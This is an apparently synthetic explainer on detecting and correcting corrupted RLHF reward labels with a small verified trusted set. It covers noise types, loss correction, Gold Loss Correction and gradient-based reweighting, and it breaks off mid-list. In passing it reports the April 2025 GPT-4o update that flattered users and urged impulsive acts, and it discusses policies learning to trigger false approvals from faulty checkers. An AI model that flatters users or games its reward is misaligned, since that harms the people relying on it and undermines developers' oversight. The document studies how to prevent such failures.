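# Detecting and correcting corrupted reward signals with a small trusted feedback set

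## Reward signals, their errors and the case for a trusted set

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on judgements of its outputs instead of on a written definition of a good output. Companies use it to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The judgements come from paid annotators, users and often other AI models, and some of them are wrong. Checking them all would cost too much, but carefully checking a few hundred or a few thousand is usually affordable. Researchers have studied whether such a small verified collection, called a trusted set, is enough to find and repair the errors in the rest.

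### From feedback to reward

The developer begins by collecting feedback, most often by having an annotator read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the variants: a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, an eight-point scale with no tie option, a score from 1 to 5 for a single answer, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons of chat products. Much of this detail is lost before training. Early work that used the eight-point scale, for instance, still reduced each judgement to a binary signal. A developer can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. A comparison label only shows which of the two answers is better, so it can be correct even when both answers are false.

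Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, so many teams fall back on AI judges or on data that others have collected. Several recent papers take the resulting data as their starting point. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), for example, describes preference data as noisy, mixed in origin and often produced by language models acting as judges.

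Next the developer fits a reward model, a model that gives each answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rate sports teams. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the chance that a judge prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

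Suppose answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so a should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same figure, because only the gap matters. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

The scores are unknown, so training adjusts them until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula. For each comparison, the loss, which training reduces, is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the record shows a as the winner. If the annotator clicked on b by mistake, the loss is 1.31, and training reduces it by lowering the score of the better answer and raising the score of the worse one.

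Ratings of single answers need no such formula, since the reward model can predict the thumbs-up or thumbs-down directly. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this type of feedback in *CleanRM*, a method for repairing reward models with a few verified labels. They point out that users of a product seldom compare two answers but leave clicks and likes all the time.

In the last step, the reward model trains the policy, the model that will talk to users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. The policy writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. The policy learns only from the scores, not the labels behind them, so a score based on bad labels trains it just as a sound score would. In mathematics and programming, developers often replace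 the reward model with an automatic checker, which compares a final answer with a stored one or runs a program against tests. This feedback is also sometimes wrong.

### Four kinds of corruption

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge can pick the worse answer without making an error, as happens 27 times in 100 in the example above. In one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels from a simulated Bradley–Terry judge differed from the noiseless labels. Disagreement of this kind falls mostly on close pairs and carries information about how close they are, so a reward model with enough data can average it out. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from preferences, contrasts it with a judge who always knows the better option but gives the opposite label with a fixed probability. Such a judge mislabels easy comparisons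 as often as hard ones, and no set of scores can account for the resulting labels. Only departures of this second kind, from the answer a careful and competent judge would settle on, count as corruption here.

*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018), an early and influential paper on image and text classifiers, describes label noise as the probability of each recorded label given the right label and the example. This description covers most kinds of corruption, which differ in how much the probability depends on the right label and on the example.

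When labeling errors are random slips, every label has the same flip rate, which is the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the right one. An annotator who knows which answer is better but hits the wrong button once in twenty times has a flip rate of 5%, whether the prompt concerns a recipe or a tax form. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this symmetric noise. When there are more than two possible labels, symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the wrong ones.

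Class-dependent noise has a rate that depends on the right label and on nothing else. Automatic checkers come close to it. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the example of a checker that compares strings of characters and rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the stored solution reads (6 − e²)/6e², which is the same number. A checker of this type turns away many right answers and lets few wrong ones through. Suppose it fails 15% of the right answers and passes 1% of the wrong ones. Those rates, with their complements, fill a small table known as the transition matrix, which lists the probability of each recorded label for each right label:

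| Right label | Recorded as right | Recorded as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85% | 15% |
| Wrong | 1% | 99% |

If half of all answers are right, about 13% of the checker's "wrong" verdicts are mistaken, compared with about 1% of its "right" verdicts. When the feedback compares two answers, the two classes are "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better". An AI judge biased towards whichever answer comes first therefore produces class-dependent noise. Plesner and colleagues list this positional bias among the well-documented failures of AI judges.

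The checker fits the description only roughly, because which right answers it rejects depends on how the policy wrote them. This makes the noise instance-dependent, meaning that its rate varies with the example. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of answers. In one pair, the user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and one answer moves it to 2 PM, so nearly every annotator will choose correctly. In the other, one answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and annotators split. They therefore give each example x its own two flip rates, μ(x) for a good answer recorded as bad and ν(x) for a bad answer recorded as good.

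Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, build several such patterns into a simulated teacher that compares clips of robot movement. In one version, the flip rate depends on how alike the clips are. It can be set to 1/d², capped at 1, for instance, where d is the distance between the clips. Clips at a distance of 5 then get a wrong label 4% of the time, and clips at a distance of 2 get one 25% of the time. At a distance of 1 or less the label is always wrong, whereas a teacher who guessed would be right half the time. They also describe a pair of clips that differ in a detail the teacher overlooks, a barely visible football. RIME, a method for filtering out wrong preference labels, was designed for uniform errors. With this type of noise, its performance fell sharply in some settings, and algorithms with no filter did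 better in most settings.

The known patterns of reward error in language models are more ordinary. Lambert lists a preference for long answers, certain formatting, attractive openings and agreement with the user. Agreement became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI withdrew it within days and concluded that several changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. The clicks accurately recorded what people liked, but they were a biased measure of which answers served people well, so collecting more of them would not have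 helped.

The remaining kind is deliberate falsification. For example, an annotator who wants the finished assistant to lean towards a political party may mark answers that favour the party as better, whatever their quality. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that most work on combining the preferences of different groups assumes truthful labels, although annotators can gain influence over the policy by misreporting their preferences. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) models an adversary who sees each correct label before deciding whether to flip it, up to a total budget of C flips. A budget describes this threat better than an error rate does, because the damage depends on which labels are flipped. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern a particular medicine. A thousand random errors would spoil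 about ten of those comparisons, while an adversary with a thousand flips could reverse all of them, and the overall error rate would be 1% in both cases.

Real feedback mixes all of these, and the mixture varies between annotators. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) criticises the standard definitions because both class-dependent and instance-dependent models assume that one process produced every label in the dataset.

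### What makes a set trusted

Why the noisy feedback cannot correct itself is easiest to see in the equation that Pan and colleagues use for a single rated answer:

P(recorded as good) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(truly good) + ν.

Suppose 60% of the ratings for some type of answer are positive. It could be that 60% of the answers are good and every rating is correct. It could also be that all of them are good and users marked down 40% by mistake (μ = 0.4, ν = 0), or that none are good and 60% of users rated them positively because the answers flattered them (μ = 0, ν = 0.6). All three cases would produce the same share of positive ratings, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would only make the 60% estimate more precise. In general, the flip rates can't be identified from noisy feedback alone, so distinguishing these cases requires outside information.

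A trusted set is a small collection of examples whose labels someone has verified. Hendrycks and colleagues define the trusted fraction as t/(t + u), where t is the number of trusted examples and u the number of untrusted ones, and assume it is far below 1. In their example, a program labels web images using the surrounding text, and experts annotate a smaller batch. For RLHF, Pan and colleagues suggest getting trusted labels from expert audits or from several independent annotations of the same example. In their experiments, they set aside 5% of the training data as the trusted set.

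Trusted examples can be fresh or re-labelled. Fresh examples, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, are new prompts and answers that have only a verified label. With no recorded label to check against the verified one, flip rates have to be inferred by comparing the verified labels with the predictions of a model trained on the noisy data. Re-labelled examples are taken from the noisy set and have both the recorded label and the verified one. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind by Veit and others, in which a network learned from human-verified labels how to clean noisy ones.

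Re-labelled examples show errors directly. If an expert re-examines 500 randomly chosen comparisons and overturns 60, the flip rate is about 12%. If a long, weak answer had beaten a short, good one in 50 of those 60, the expert has also found a pattern in the errors. The random choice matters because an audit of suspicious examples measures the flip rate only among those examples. A developer who has only fresh examples can turn them into re-labelled ones by sending them through the ordinary annotation process and recording the labels.

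Unlike a trusted set, an ordinary validation set usually gets its labels from the same source as the training labels, with the same faults. Developers hold it out of training to compare models and decide when to stop. A reward model that has learned to favour long responses will then score well on validation, because the validation labels favour them too. To reproduce this situation, Pan and colleagues corrupt the validation data in the same way as the training data and keep only the final test data clean. OpenAI met a version of this problem in practice. Before releasing the flattering update, the company ran a trial with a small number of users. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the results appeared to show that people liked the new model.

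The boundary depends on how data are verified and used, and some projects fall on both sides of it. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, people verified a "gold" set under a strict protocol. This set served as validation data for finding the weaknesses of a reward model trained on a larger "silver" set labelled by language models, and it guided the choice of which examples needed new labels. Examples that have guided a correction are poor evidence of whether it worked, so a careful project keeps a separate verified portion for the final test.

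### The argument in five premises

The case for spending money on a trusted set, and then relying on the reward it helps to repair, rests on five premises.

1. The errors follow a pattern that a few trusted labels can reveal. Five hundred verified comparisons cannot correct a hundred thousand one at a time. They can only support a general rule, such as a flip rate for each class or a tendency to over-rate long answers, which a method then applies to examples that nobody has checked.

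2. Correcting the noisy data beats training on the trusted labels alone. Anyone who owns a trusted set has the option of discarding everything else, and Hendrycks and colleagues include that option among their baselines. A correction has to earn its place against it, and a comparison with uncorrected training does not settle the matter.

3. The correction holds once a policy optimises against the reward. A reward model can be accurate on the answers in its dataset and wrong about answers that only a trained policy would produce. Training moves the policy towards whatever gets a high score, mistaken scores included. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat corrupt reward as a harder problem than noisy reward for a related reason: the observed reward may be biased, so it need not average out to the true one.

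4. The trusted set is itself clean. Verification is also labelling. The people who do it can be tired, can share the biases of the first annotators, or can have reasons of their own to falsify.

5. Someone is able to give right labels. The fourth premise concerns whether the verifiers did their work properly, and this one concerns whether the work is possible at all. An expert may be unable to tell which of two long proofs contains the error. In other cases the standard itself is in dispute: when Pan and colleagues count annotators who chose sympathy over practical help as mistaken, they do so by stipulating that the true preference is for practical help.

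## Correcting the loss with an estimated flip rate

Loss correction keeps the noisy labels and changes the loss function. If the errors occur at fixed rates, a developer can choose a loss whose average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the correct ones. The trusted set is then needed only to estimate the error rates. With two possible labels there are two rates, or one if the noise is symmetric, so even a small set might be enough.

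### The unbiased loss for two labels

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived such a formula for class-dependent noise. Call the two labels + and −, and let ℓ(+) and ℓ(−) be the ordinary loss of a prediction under each. Let ρ₊ be the probability that an example whose right label is + carries a recorded −, and ρ₋ the probability of the opposite mistake. The corrected loss has a value c(+) for examples recorded as + and a value c(−) for examples recorded as −. These values must satisfy two equations:

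(1 − ρ₊) c(+) + ρ₊ c(−) = ℓ(+)

(1 − ρ₋) c(−) + ρ₋ c(+) = ℓ(−)

The top line concerns examples whose right label is +. A share 1 − ρ₊ of them has the correct record and the rest the wrong one, so the left side is their average corrected loss. The right side is the loss they would have had with clean labels. The bottom line makes the same demand for examples whose right label is −. To solve for c(+), multiply the top line by 1 − ρ₋ and the bottom line by ρ₊, then subtract, which removes c(−). The same steps give c(−):

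c(+) = [(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(+) − ρ₊ ℓ(−)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

c(−) = [(1 − ρ₊) ℓ(−) − ρ₋ ℓ(+)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

With a symmetric flip rate of 0.3, the divisor is 0.4, and the corrected loss is 1.75 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.75 times the loss on the opposite label. The earlier pair of answers, with scores 2 and 1, has an ordinary loss of 0.31 if the recorded label is right and 1.31 if it is wrong. The corrected losses are −0.44 and 2.06. Seven records in ten are correct, so the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.44) + 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.31, which is the ordinary loss on the right label. The errors cancel only on average, because the correction doesn't identify or repair the wrong records.

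The formula also applies directly to preference data. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) uses it in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its method, rDPO, uses one flip rate for the whole dataset. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives unbiased losses for both reward models and DPO.

### High flip rates

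The correction increases variance. It widens the gap between the losses for the two possible records by a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). The table shows the effect on the example pair, whose ordinary losses differ by exactly 1.

| Symmetric flip rate | Weight on recorded label | Weight on opposite label | Variance of the corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 |
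| 40% | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 625 |

The variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons averaged, so a developer needs about 19 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 45% as at 30% for the same precision. When the two rates sum to 1, the divisor is zero and no amount of data helps. This happens with a checker that passes 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, because its verdict doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

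Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound on the trained model's error in which one term grows with the same factor. Their experiments show the effect on small datasets. On 270 heart-disease cases, the corrected loss gave 83% accuracy when a fifth of the labels were flipped and 57% when two fifths were flipped, compared with about 56% for always predicting the more common class.

Some reward models in use have flip rates in the difficult range. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply the formula to rewards of 0 or 1 and measure the rates on a labelled calibration set. One reward model for mathematics accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones, for a sum of 0.41. Another, for computer programs, accepted 53% of wrong ones and rejected 23% of right ones, for a sum of 0.76. At that sum, the correction multiplies the difference in reward between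 an accepted and a rejected program by about 4.2. The team made its wrong answers by altering numbers in right solutions and adding bugs to working code, and a reward model may be better or worse at catching a policy's own mistakes.

### What a wrong estimate does

A developer never has the exact rate. If the true symmetric flip rate is r and the developer enters an estimate e, the average corrected loss is

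[(1 − r − e) ℓ(right) + (r − e) ℓ(opposite)] / (1 − 2e).

The two weights always add up to 1, and the weight on the opposite label is zero only if e = r. With a true rate of 0.30 and an estimate of 0.25, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so training behaves as if 10% of the labels were wrong instead of the original 30%. With an estimate of 0.35, they are 1.17 and −0.17. The negative weight overcorrects, pushing the model away from the opposite label more strongly than clean data would justify.

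In a reward model, underestimating the flip rate shrinks the gap between two answers' scores, and overestimating it widens the gap. If the true gap is 1, minimising the average loss gives a gap of 0.78 with the low estimate and 1.44 with the high one. When an uncorrupted judge would choose the better answer more than 87.5% of the time, no finite gap minimises the loss under the high estimate, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart until something else stops it. Underestimating is therefore the safer mistake. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) suggest a cautious adjustment of this sort, mixing the estimated noise with an assumption of no noise before computing the correction.

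The estimated flip rate can easily be off by five points, since a random audit of 300 comparisons that finds a 30% flip rate has a margin of error of about that much either way. An error of this size does more damage when the true rate is higher. If the true rate is 45% and the estimate is 40%, the corrected loss still has the equivalent of 25% wrong labels.

Natarajan and colleagues also tested wrong estimates, and found their classifiers fairly robust when the supplied rates were off by 0.1 to 0.4. This is largely because the formula gives the right label the larger weight as long as r and e are both below one half, so the model that picks the more likely label is still the best one. Accuracy depends only on which label the model picks. The result is less reassuring for reward models, which also have to get the size of their score gaps right.

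### Backward and forward correction

With more than two labels, the correction needs the full transition matrix, T. Patrini and colleagues give two ways to use it.

Backward correction generalises the two equations. Put the ordinary losses for all possible labels into a column ℓ and multiply it by the inverse of the matrix:

corrected losses = T⁻¹ ℓ.

Averaging over the noise multiplies the result by T, which cancels the inverse and leaves the clean losses. For the answer checker described earlier, which fails 15% of right answers and passes 1% of wrong ones, an answer recorded as right gets 1.18 times the loss for "right" minus 0.18 times the loss for "wrong". An answer recorded as wrong gets 1.01 times the loss for "wrong" minus 0.01 times the loss for "right". The "right" verdict is more trustworthy but gets the larger adjustment, because the checker fails 15% of right answers and the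 ones it passes must be weighted more heavily to make up for them.

Forward correction changes the prediction instead. The network estimates the probabilities p of the right labels, multiplication by the matrix turns these into probabilities of the recorded labels, and the loss compares that result with the record:

corrected loss = −log of the recorded label's entry in Tᵀp.

Suppose the network gives an answer a 99% probability of being right, and the checker has rejected it. The ordinary loss is −log 0.01, or 4.6. With the correction, the probability of a rejection is 0.15 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.16, and the loss is 1.8. The loss for a confident prediction that contradicts the record is much smaller when the checker is known to make that mistake. After training, the developer drops the matrix and uses the network's estimate p.

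Backward correction has the stronger theoretical guarantee. Its corrected loss equals the clean loss on average for every possible model, whereas forward correction guarantees only that the best model is the same, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. In practice, forward correction usually works better. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) leaves backward correction out of its main analysis because the negative weights allow the loss to fall without limit, and training can collapse. In the example with a flip rate of 0.3, the corrected loss on a single comparison is the ordinary loss minus 0.75 times the score gap in favour of the recorded winner. A network that can memorise individual comparisons can keep lowering this loss by widening the gap.

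Patrini and colleagues compared backward and forward correction on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. They changed 60% of the labels in each class to that of a similar class. Without correction, the network classified 17.1% of the test images correctly. With the true matrix, backward correction reached 36.8% and forward correction reached 68.4%, about the same as training on clean labels. Each result comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

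Forward correction worked much less well when they had to estimate the matrix from the noisy labels alone. Their estimator trains a network on the noisy data and finds the image with the highest predicted probability for each class. It treats this image as a certain member of the class and uses the network's predictions for it as a row of the matrix. The assumption that such perfect examples exist replaces the information that a trusted set would provide. On CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, forward correction with this matrix scored 15.9%, slightly worse than no correction. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and more images of each, it scored 77.6%, compared with 53.6% without correction and 87.6% with the true matrix. More recent work provides guarantees for such estimates. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), for instance,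 shows that the error of its estimate stays small if the algorithm's learning step succeeds.

Forward correction can fail even with a perfect matrix. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* gave it the true error probabilities for every example, yet accuracy peaked early in training and then fell to the level of the uncorrected baseline. One simple explanation is memorisation. With a flip rate of 0.3, a recorded label is more likely to have been kept (0.7) than flipped (0.3), so the forward loss on any single example is lowest when the network is certain of the recorded label. A network that fits every example separately therefore reaches the same result as uncorrected training. The correction's guarantee holds only while the network has to find one rule for many similar examples. Stopping early helps, but choosing when to stop requires trusted validation labels.

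### Gold Loss Correction

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues used trusted labels to address the estimation problem. Their three-step method, Gold Loss Correction, works with fresh trusted examples.

1. Train a network on the noisy set to predict the recorded label of any example.

2. Run this network on the trusted examples. For each class, average its predicted probabilities over the trusted examples whose verified label is that class. The averages form one row of the estimated transition matrix.

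3. Train a new network on all the data, with forward correction for the noisy examples and the ordinary loss for the trusted ones.

Suppose the trusted set contains 50 photographs of cats, and the network from the first step gives them an average probability of 70% for "cat", 25% for "dog" and 5% for everything else. These averages form the cat row of the matrix, an estimate that 70% of cats are labeled correctly and 25% are labeled "dog". Fifty photographs can give a usable estimate of a few averages, even though they are far too few to train a network to recognize cats.

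Averaging the probabilities is more accurate than the simpler method of counting how often each class is the network's top prediction. If 70% of cats are labeled "dog", the network's top prediction will be "dog" for nearly every cat, and counting will give a rate close to 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested counting and found that its matrices were heavily biased.

The second step assumes that, given the example, the right label provides no further information about the recorded label. This conditional independence can be written as p(recorded | right, example) = p(recorded | example). Without it, the network's prediction, which uses only the example, could not replace the probability needed for the matrix.

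The assumption holds when whoever produced the noisy labels saw only the example, as an annotator or an AI judge normally does. It also holds when each example has only one possible right label, because the label then adds no information beyond the example. It can fail when the example doesn't determine the right label and the noise acts on that label. For example, careful judges might split evenly on some pairs of answers, and a data-entry fault might then reverse 10% of their verdicts. A network can only predict 50% for these pairs, so the method would estimate a flip rate of 50% instead of 10%. An adversary who sees each verdict before deciding whether to reverse it breaks the assumption in the same way.

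The main tests date from 2018 and used image networks that are tiny by current standards. The team artificially corrupted the labels at eleven strengths, from 0 to 100%, and reported the area under the error curve, which is roughly the average error across those strengths. The results below use a trusted set of 5% of the images, or 2,500. Uniform noise replaces labels with random classes, flip noise replaces them with one particular other class, and hierarchical noise replaces them with similar classes.

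| Data and noise | Trusted labels alone | No correction | Forward, matrix from noisy labels | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 39.6 | 31.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, flip | 39.6 | 53.3 | 38.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 82.4 | 48.8 | 47.7 | 42.4 |
| CIFAR-100, flip | 82.4 | 62.1 | 61.6 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-100, hierarchical | 82.4 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 34.8 |

Gold Loss Correction beats both simple alternatives in every row, which supports the premise that correcting noisy data is better than discarding it. How much the trusted labels add depends on the noise. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, the forward method did equally well without them. The large gains come with flip noise, partly because at the highest strengths tested, most cats carry the label of another class and nothing in the noisy data shows which label is right. A few trusted examples of cats resolve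 this and make the noisy labels informative again, though errors in real feedback are rarely so regular.

When the team gave the method the true matrix in one of these settings, CIFAR-100 with flip noise and 5% trusted labels, the error fell by only 0.96 points. Recalibrating the first network's probabilities made no difference, and neither did adjusting the matrix to fit the overall frequency of each label. So for noise that follows a matrix, a modest trusted set nearly solves the estimation problem that the earlier estimator could not solve.

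Correction improves accuracy less when the label errors are real. Clothing1M consists of a million product photographs with labels taken from online shops, plus a smaller set with labels checked by people. Patrini and colleagues estimated its matrix of flip rates by comparing recorded and verified labels on 50,000 images, and forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 verified images alone gave 75.2%. Training the corrected network further on the verified images gave 80.4%, but they did not try this with an uncorrected network, so the correction's share of that gain is unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues later reached 80.7% with Gold Loss Correction, compared with 79.0% for the forward method under the same training procedure.

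### Labels from a weak classifier

One experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues comes much closer to AI-generated feedback. They trained a network briefly on clean data and had it label the images, instead of corrupting the labels with a matrix. They flattened the network's predicted probabilities and sampled each label from them. Only 40% of the labels were correct on CIFAR-10 and 7% on CIFAR-100. The figures below are percentages of test images misclassified.

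| Data | Trusted share | Trusted labels alone | No correction | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 62.9 | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.6 | 27.1 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 31.3 | 25.9 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 82.4 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 67.3 | 66.0 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 52.2 | 56.9 | 40.8 |

With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels trusted (500 images), the correction lowered the error only from 28.3% to 26.9%. Ordinary training had already reached 28.3% even though 60% of the labels were wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the weak classifier's labels had little bias. Its mistakes were scattered over many classes, so the right class could remain the most likely label for most images, and a network trained on enough of them would learn it with little need for a correction.

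The conditional-independence assumption holds exactly here because the weak classifier saw only the image, so a violation of that assumption can't explain the small gain. Forward correction also assumes that every image in a class has the same error probabilities. A weak classifier violates this assumption because its chance of mistaking a cat for a dog varies from image to image, while the matrix contains only the average error rates for each class.

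The gains grew with the trusted set, reaching 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 when 10% of the data was trusted. Much of that gain depends on the quality of the matrix. With the same trusted images, a version that estimated its matrix from noisy labels got 22.9% wrong, compared with 19.2% for the full method. But a developer with 100,000 comparisons would have to verify 10,000 of them to reach that 10% share.

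In current practice, an AI judge usually outputs its most probable verdict, whereas the experiment's weak classifier drew labels at random from flattened probabilities. The judge's mistakes are therefore likely to repeat on similar examples, and more data will not average them out. This leaves more error to correct, but a transition matrix can correct only the part that depends on the class.

### One rate for unlike examples

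For comparisons, that part may be very small. If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, "the first is better" and "the second is better" have the same error rate, and the matrix reduces to a single flip rate. Correcting for a single rate below one half stretches or shrinks the score gaps but does not change which answer is more likely to win. Suppose annotators prefer a long, weak answer to a short, good one 60% of the time. With a flip rate of 0.2, the correction raises this to (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 67%, so the reward model becomes more confident in the weak answer.

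An average flip rate can also be correct overall and still be wrong for every comparison. Suppose half of the comparisons are easy and have no errors, and the other half are hard and have a flip rate of 40%. A random audit will correctly report 20% overall. With e = 0.2, the formula for wrong estimates shows that the easy comparisons get weights of 1.33 and −0.33, which strongly overcorrects them, while the effect on the hard ones is the same as if a third of their labels were still wrong.

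Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a correction under such conditions. They trained a language model on mathematics problems, half of which had a wrong stored answer taken from the model's own mistakes. An automatic checker rewarded agreement with the stored answer. They used a forward correction adapted to policy training and supplied it with the true noise rates, so estimation error played no part. The correction brought no consistent gain over ordinary training on the same data, and accuracy stayed at least three points below that of a model trained on clean answers. This is unsurprising because the error rate differs between questions. The checker rejects every right solution to a question whose stored answer is wrong but may reject none when the stored answer is correct, so an average rate fits neither kind of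 question.

The same thing happened with natural errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 exercises in translating questions into database queries and found mistakes in 372. Models trained on the repaired exercises were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than models trained on the originals, but the repair required checking every exercise. Training on the originals with the correction, which adjusts for the labels' average error, again brought no consistent gain, and one model did significantly worse than with no correction.

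Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar judgement in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. They conclude that the backward and forward corrections used in policy training both assume class-dependent noise, and that nobody had tested either against false approvals that a policy can learn to trigger.

One response is to give each example its own flip rate in the corrected loss. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) does this for comparisons. A comparison's influence shrinks as its estimated flip rate approaches one half, where it reaches zero, as if the comparison had been removed from the data. Above one half, training moves towards the opposite preference. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares a separate correction for each comparison with rDPO, which uses a single global rate, and with several other methods. In simulations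 with four flip rates, the separate corrections gave the most accurate estimates of the true preferences, and they mainly adjusted the comparisons that had actually been flipped. These methods need far more information than one flip rate from an audit, because they have to judge the reliability of every label.

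## Reweighting or removing suspect labels

Reweighting gives each noisy example more or less influence on training according to how well it agrees with the trusted set, so in principle it can handle errors whose rate varies from one example to the next. It doesn't need a noise model, such as a flip rate or a transition matrix, whereas loss correction works only as well as its noise model describes the errors. A developer can also compare noisy examples with the trusted set to find suspect labels, then remove or repair them.

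### Weights from a trial step

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) proposed a weighting rule that later methods build on. The ideal weights give the lowest loss on the trusted set after training. Finding them exactly would require retraining the model for every candidate set of weights, so the rule instead uses the trusted-set loss after a single training step.

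The calculation uses gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per model parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient. Let θ stand for the parameters, gᵢ for the gradient of noisy example i, v for the average gradient of the trusted examples and α for the step size. A trial step that gives each example i the weight εᵢ moves the parameters to

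θ − α(ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + εₙgₙ).

For a small step, the change in the trusted loss is the inner product of v with this movement. (An inner product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results.) So

change in trusted loss ≈ −α[ε₁(v·g₁) + ε₂(v·g₂) + … + εₙ(v·gₙ)].

Each unit of weight on example i therefore lowers the trusted loss by about α(v·gᵢ). A positive product means that training on the example also improves the model on the trusted set, and a negative one means that it makes the model worse there. The rule sets

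wᵢ = max(v·gᵢ, 0) / (the sum of max(v·gⱼ, 0) over the batch),

discards the trial step and takes a real one with these weights. It repeats the calculation for every batch, which makes training take about three times as long. The cut-off at zero rules out negative weights, which tend to make training unstable, as they do in backward correction.

Ren and colleagues also break the product down by network layer. Each layer contributes the similarity of the two examples' inputs to that layer, multiplied by the similarity of their gradients there. A trusted example therefore mostly affects the weights of noisy examples that the network represents similarly, which is how a few trusted labels can produce a separate weight for every noisy one.

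### What the trusted set does not cover

Suppose a reward model has only two parameters, one for factual accuracy and one for tone. In every trusted comparison the two answers differ in accuracy but not in tone, so the trusted gradient is (1, 0). A batch contains three noisy comparisons:

| Noisy comparison | Gradient | Inner product with (1, 0) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 1 |
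| B | (−0.6, 0.5) | −0.6 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Training on comparison B would raise the trusted loss, perhaps because an annotator picked the less accurate answer, so the rule gives it no weight. Comparison C concerns only tone. Its label may be correct, but it also gets no weight because the trusted set contains nothing about tone. With equal weights, the average gradient would be (0.07, 0.57), and most of the step would concern tone. With the new weights, it is (0.8, 0.2). The trusted set does not check the 0.2, since A would get the same weight if its second entry were −0.2.

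In a real model, many topics share the same parameters, so the product is rarely exactly zero. A comparison on a subject missing from the trusted set will probably have a small product whose sign depends on incidental overlap. A developer who verifies only medical comparisons may then keep or discard comparisons of poems almost at random. For this method, the trusted set has to cover the range of the noisy set. It also has to be correct, because the rule has no other standard for judging examples.

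### Learning a weight from the loss

Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, replace the separate weights with one function, which takes a noisy example's current loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The function is itself a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, and it learns alongside the main model. Each round of training has three steps:

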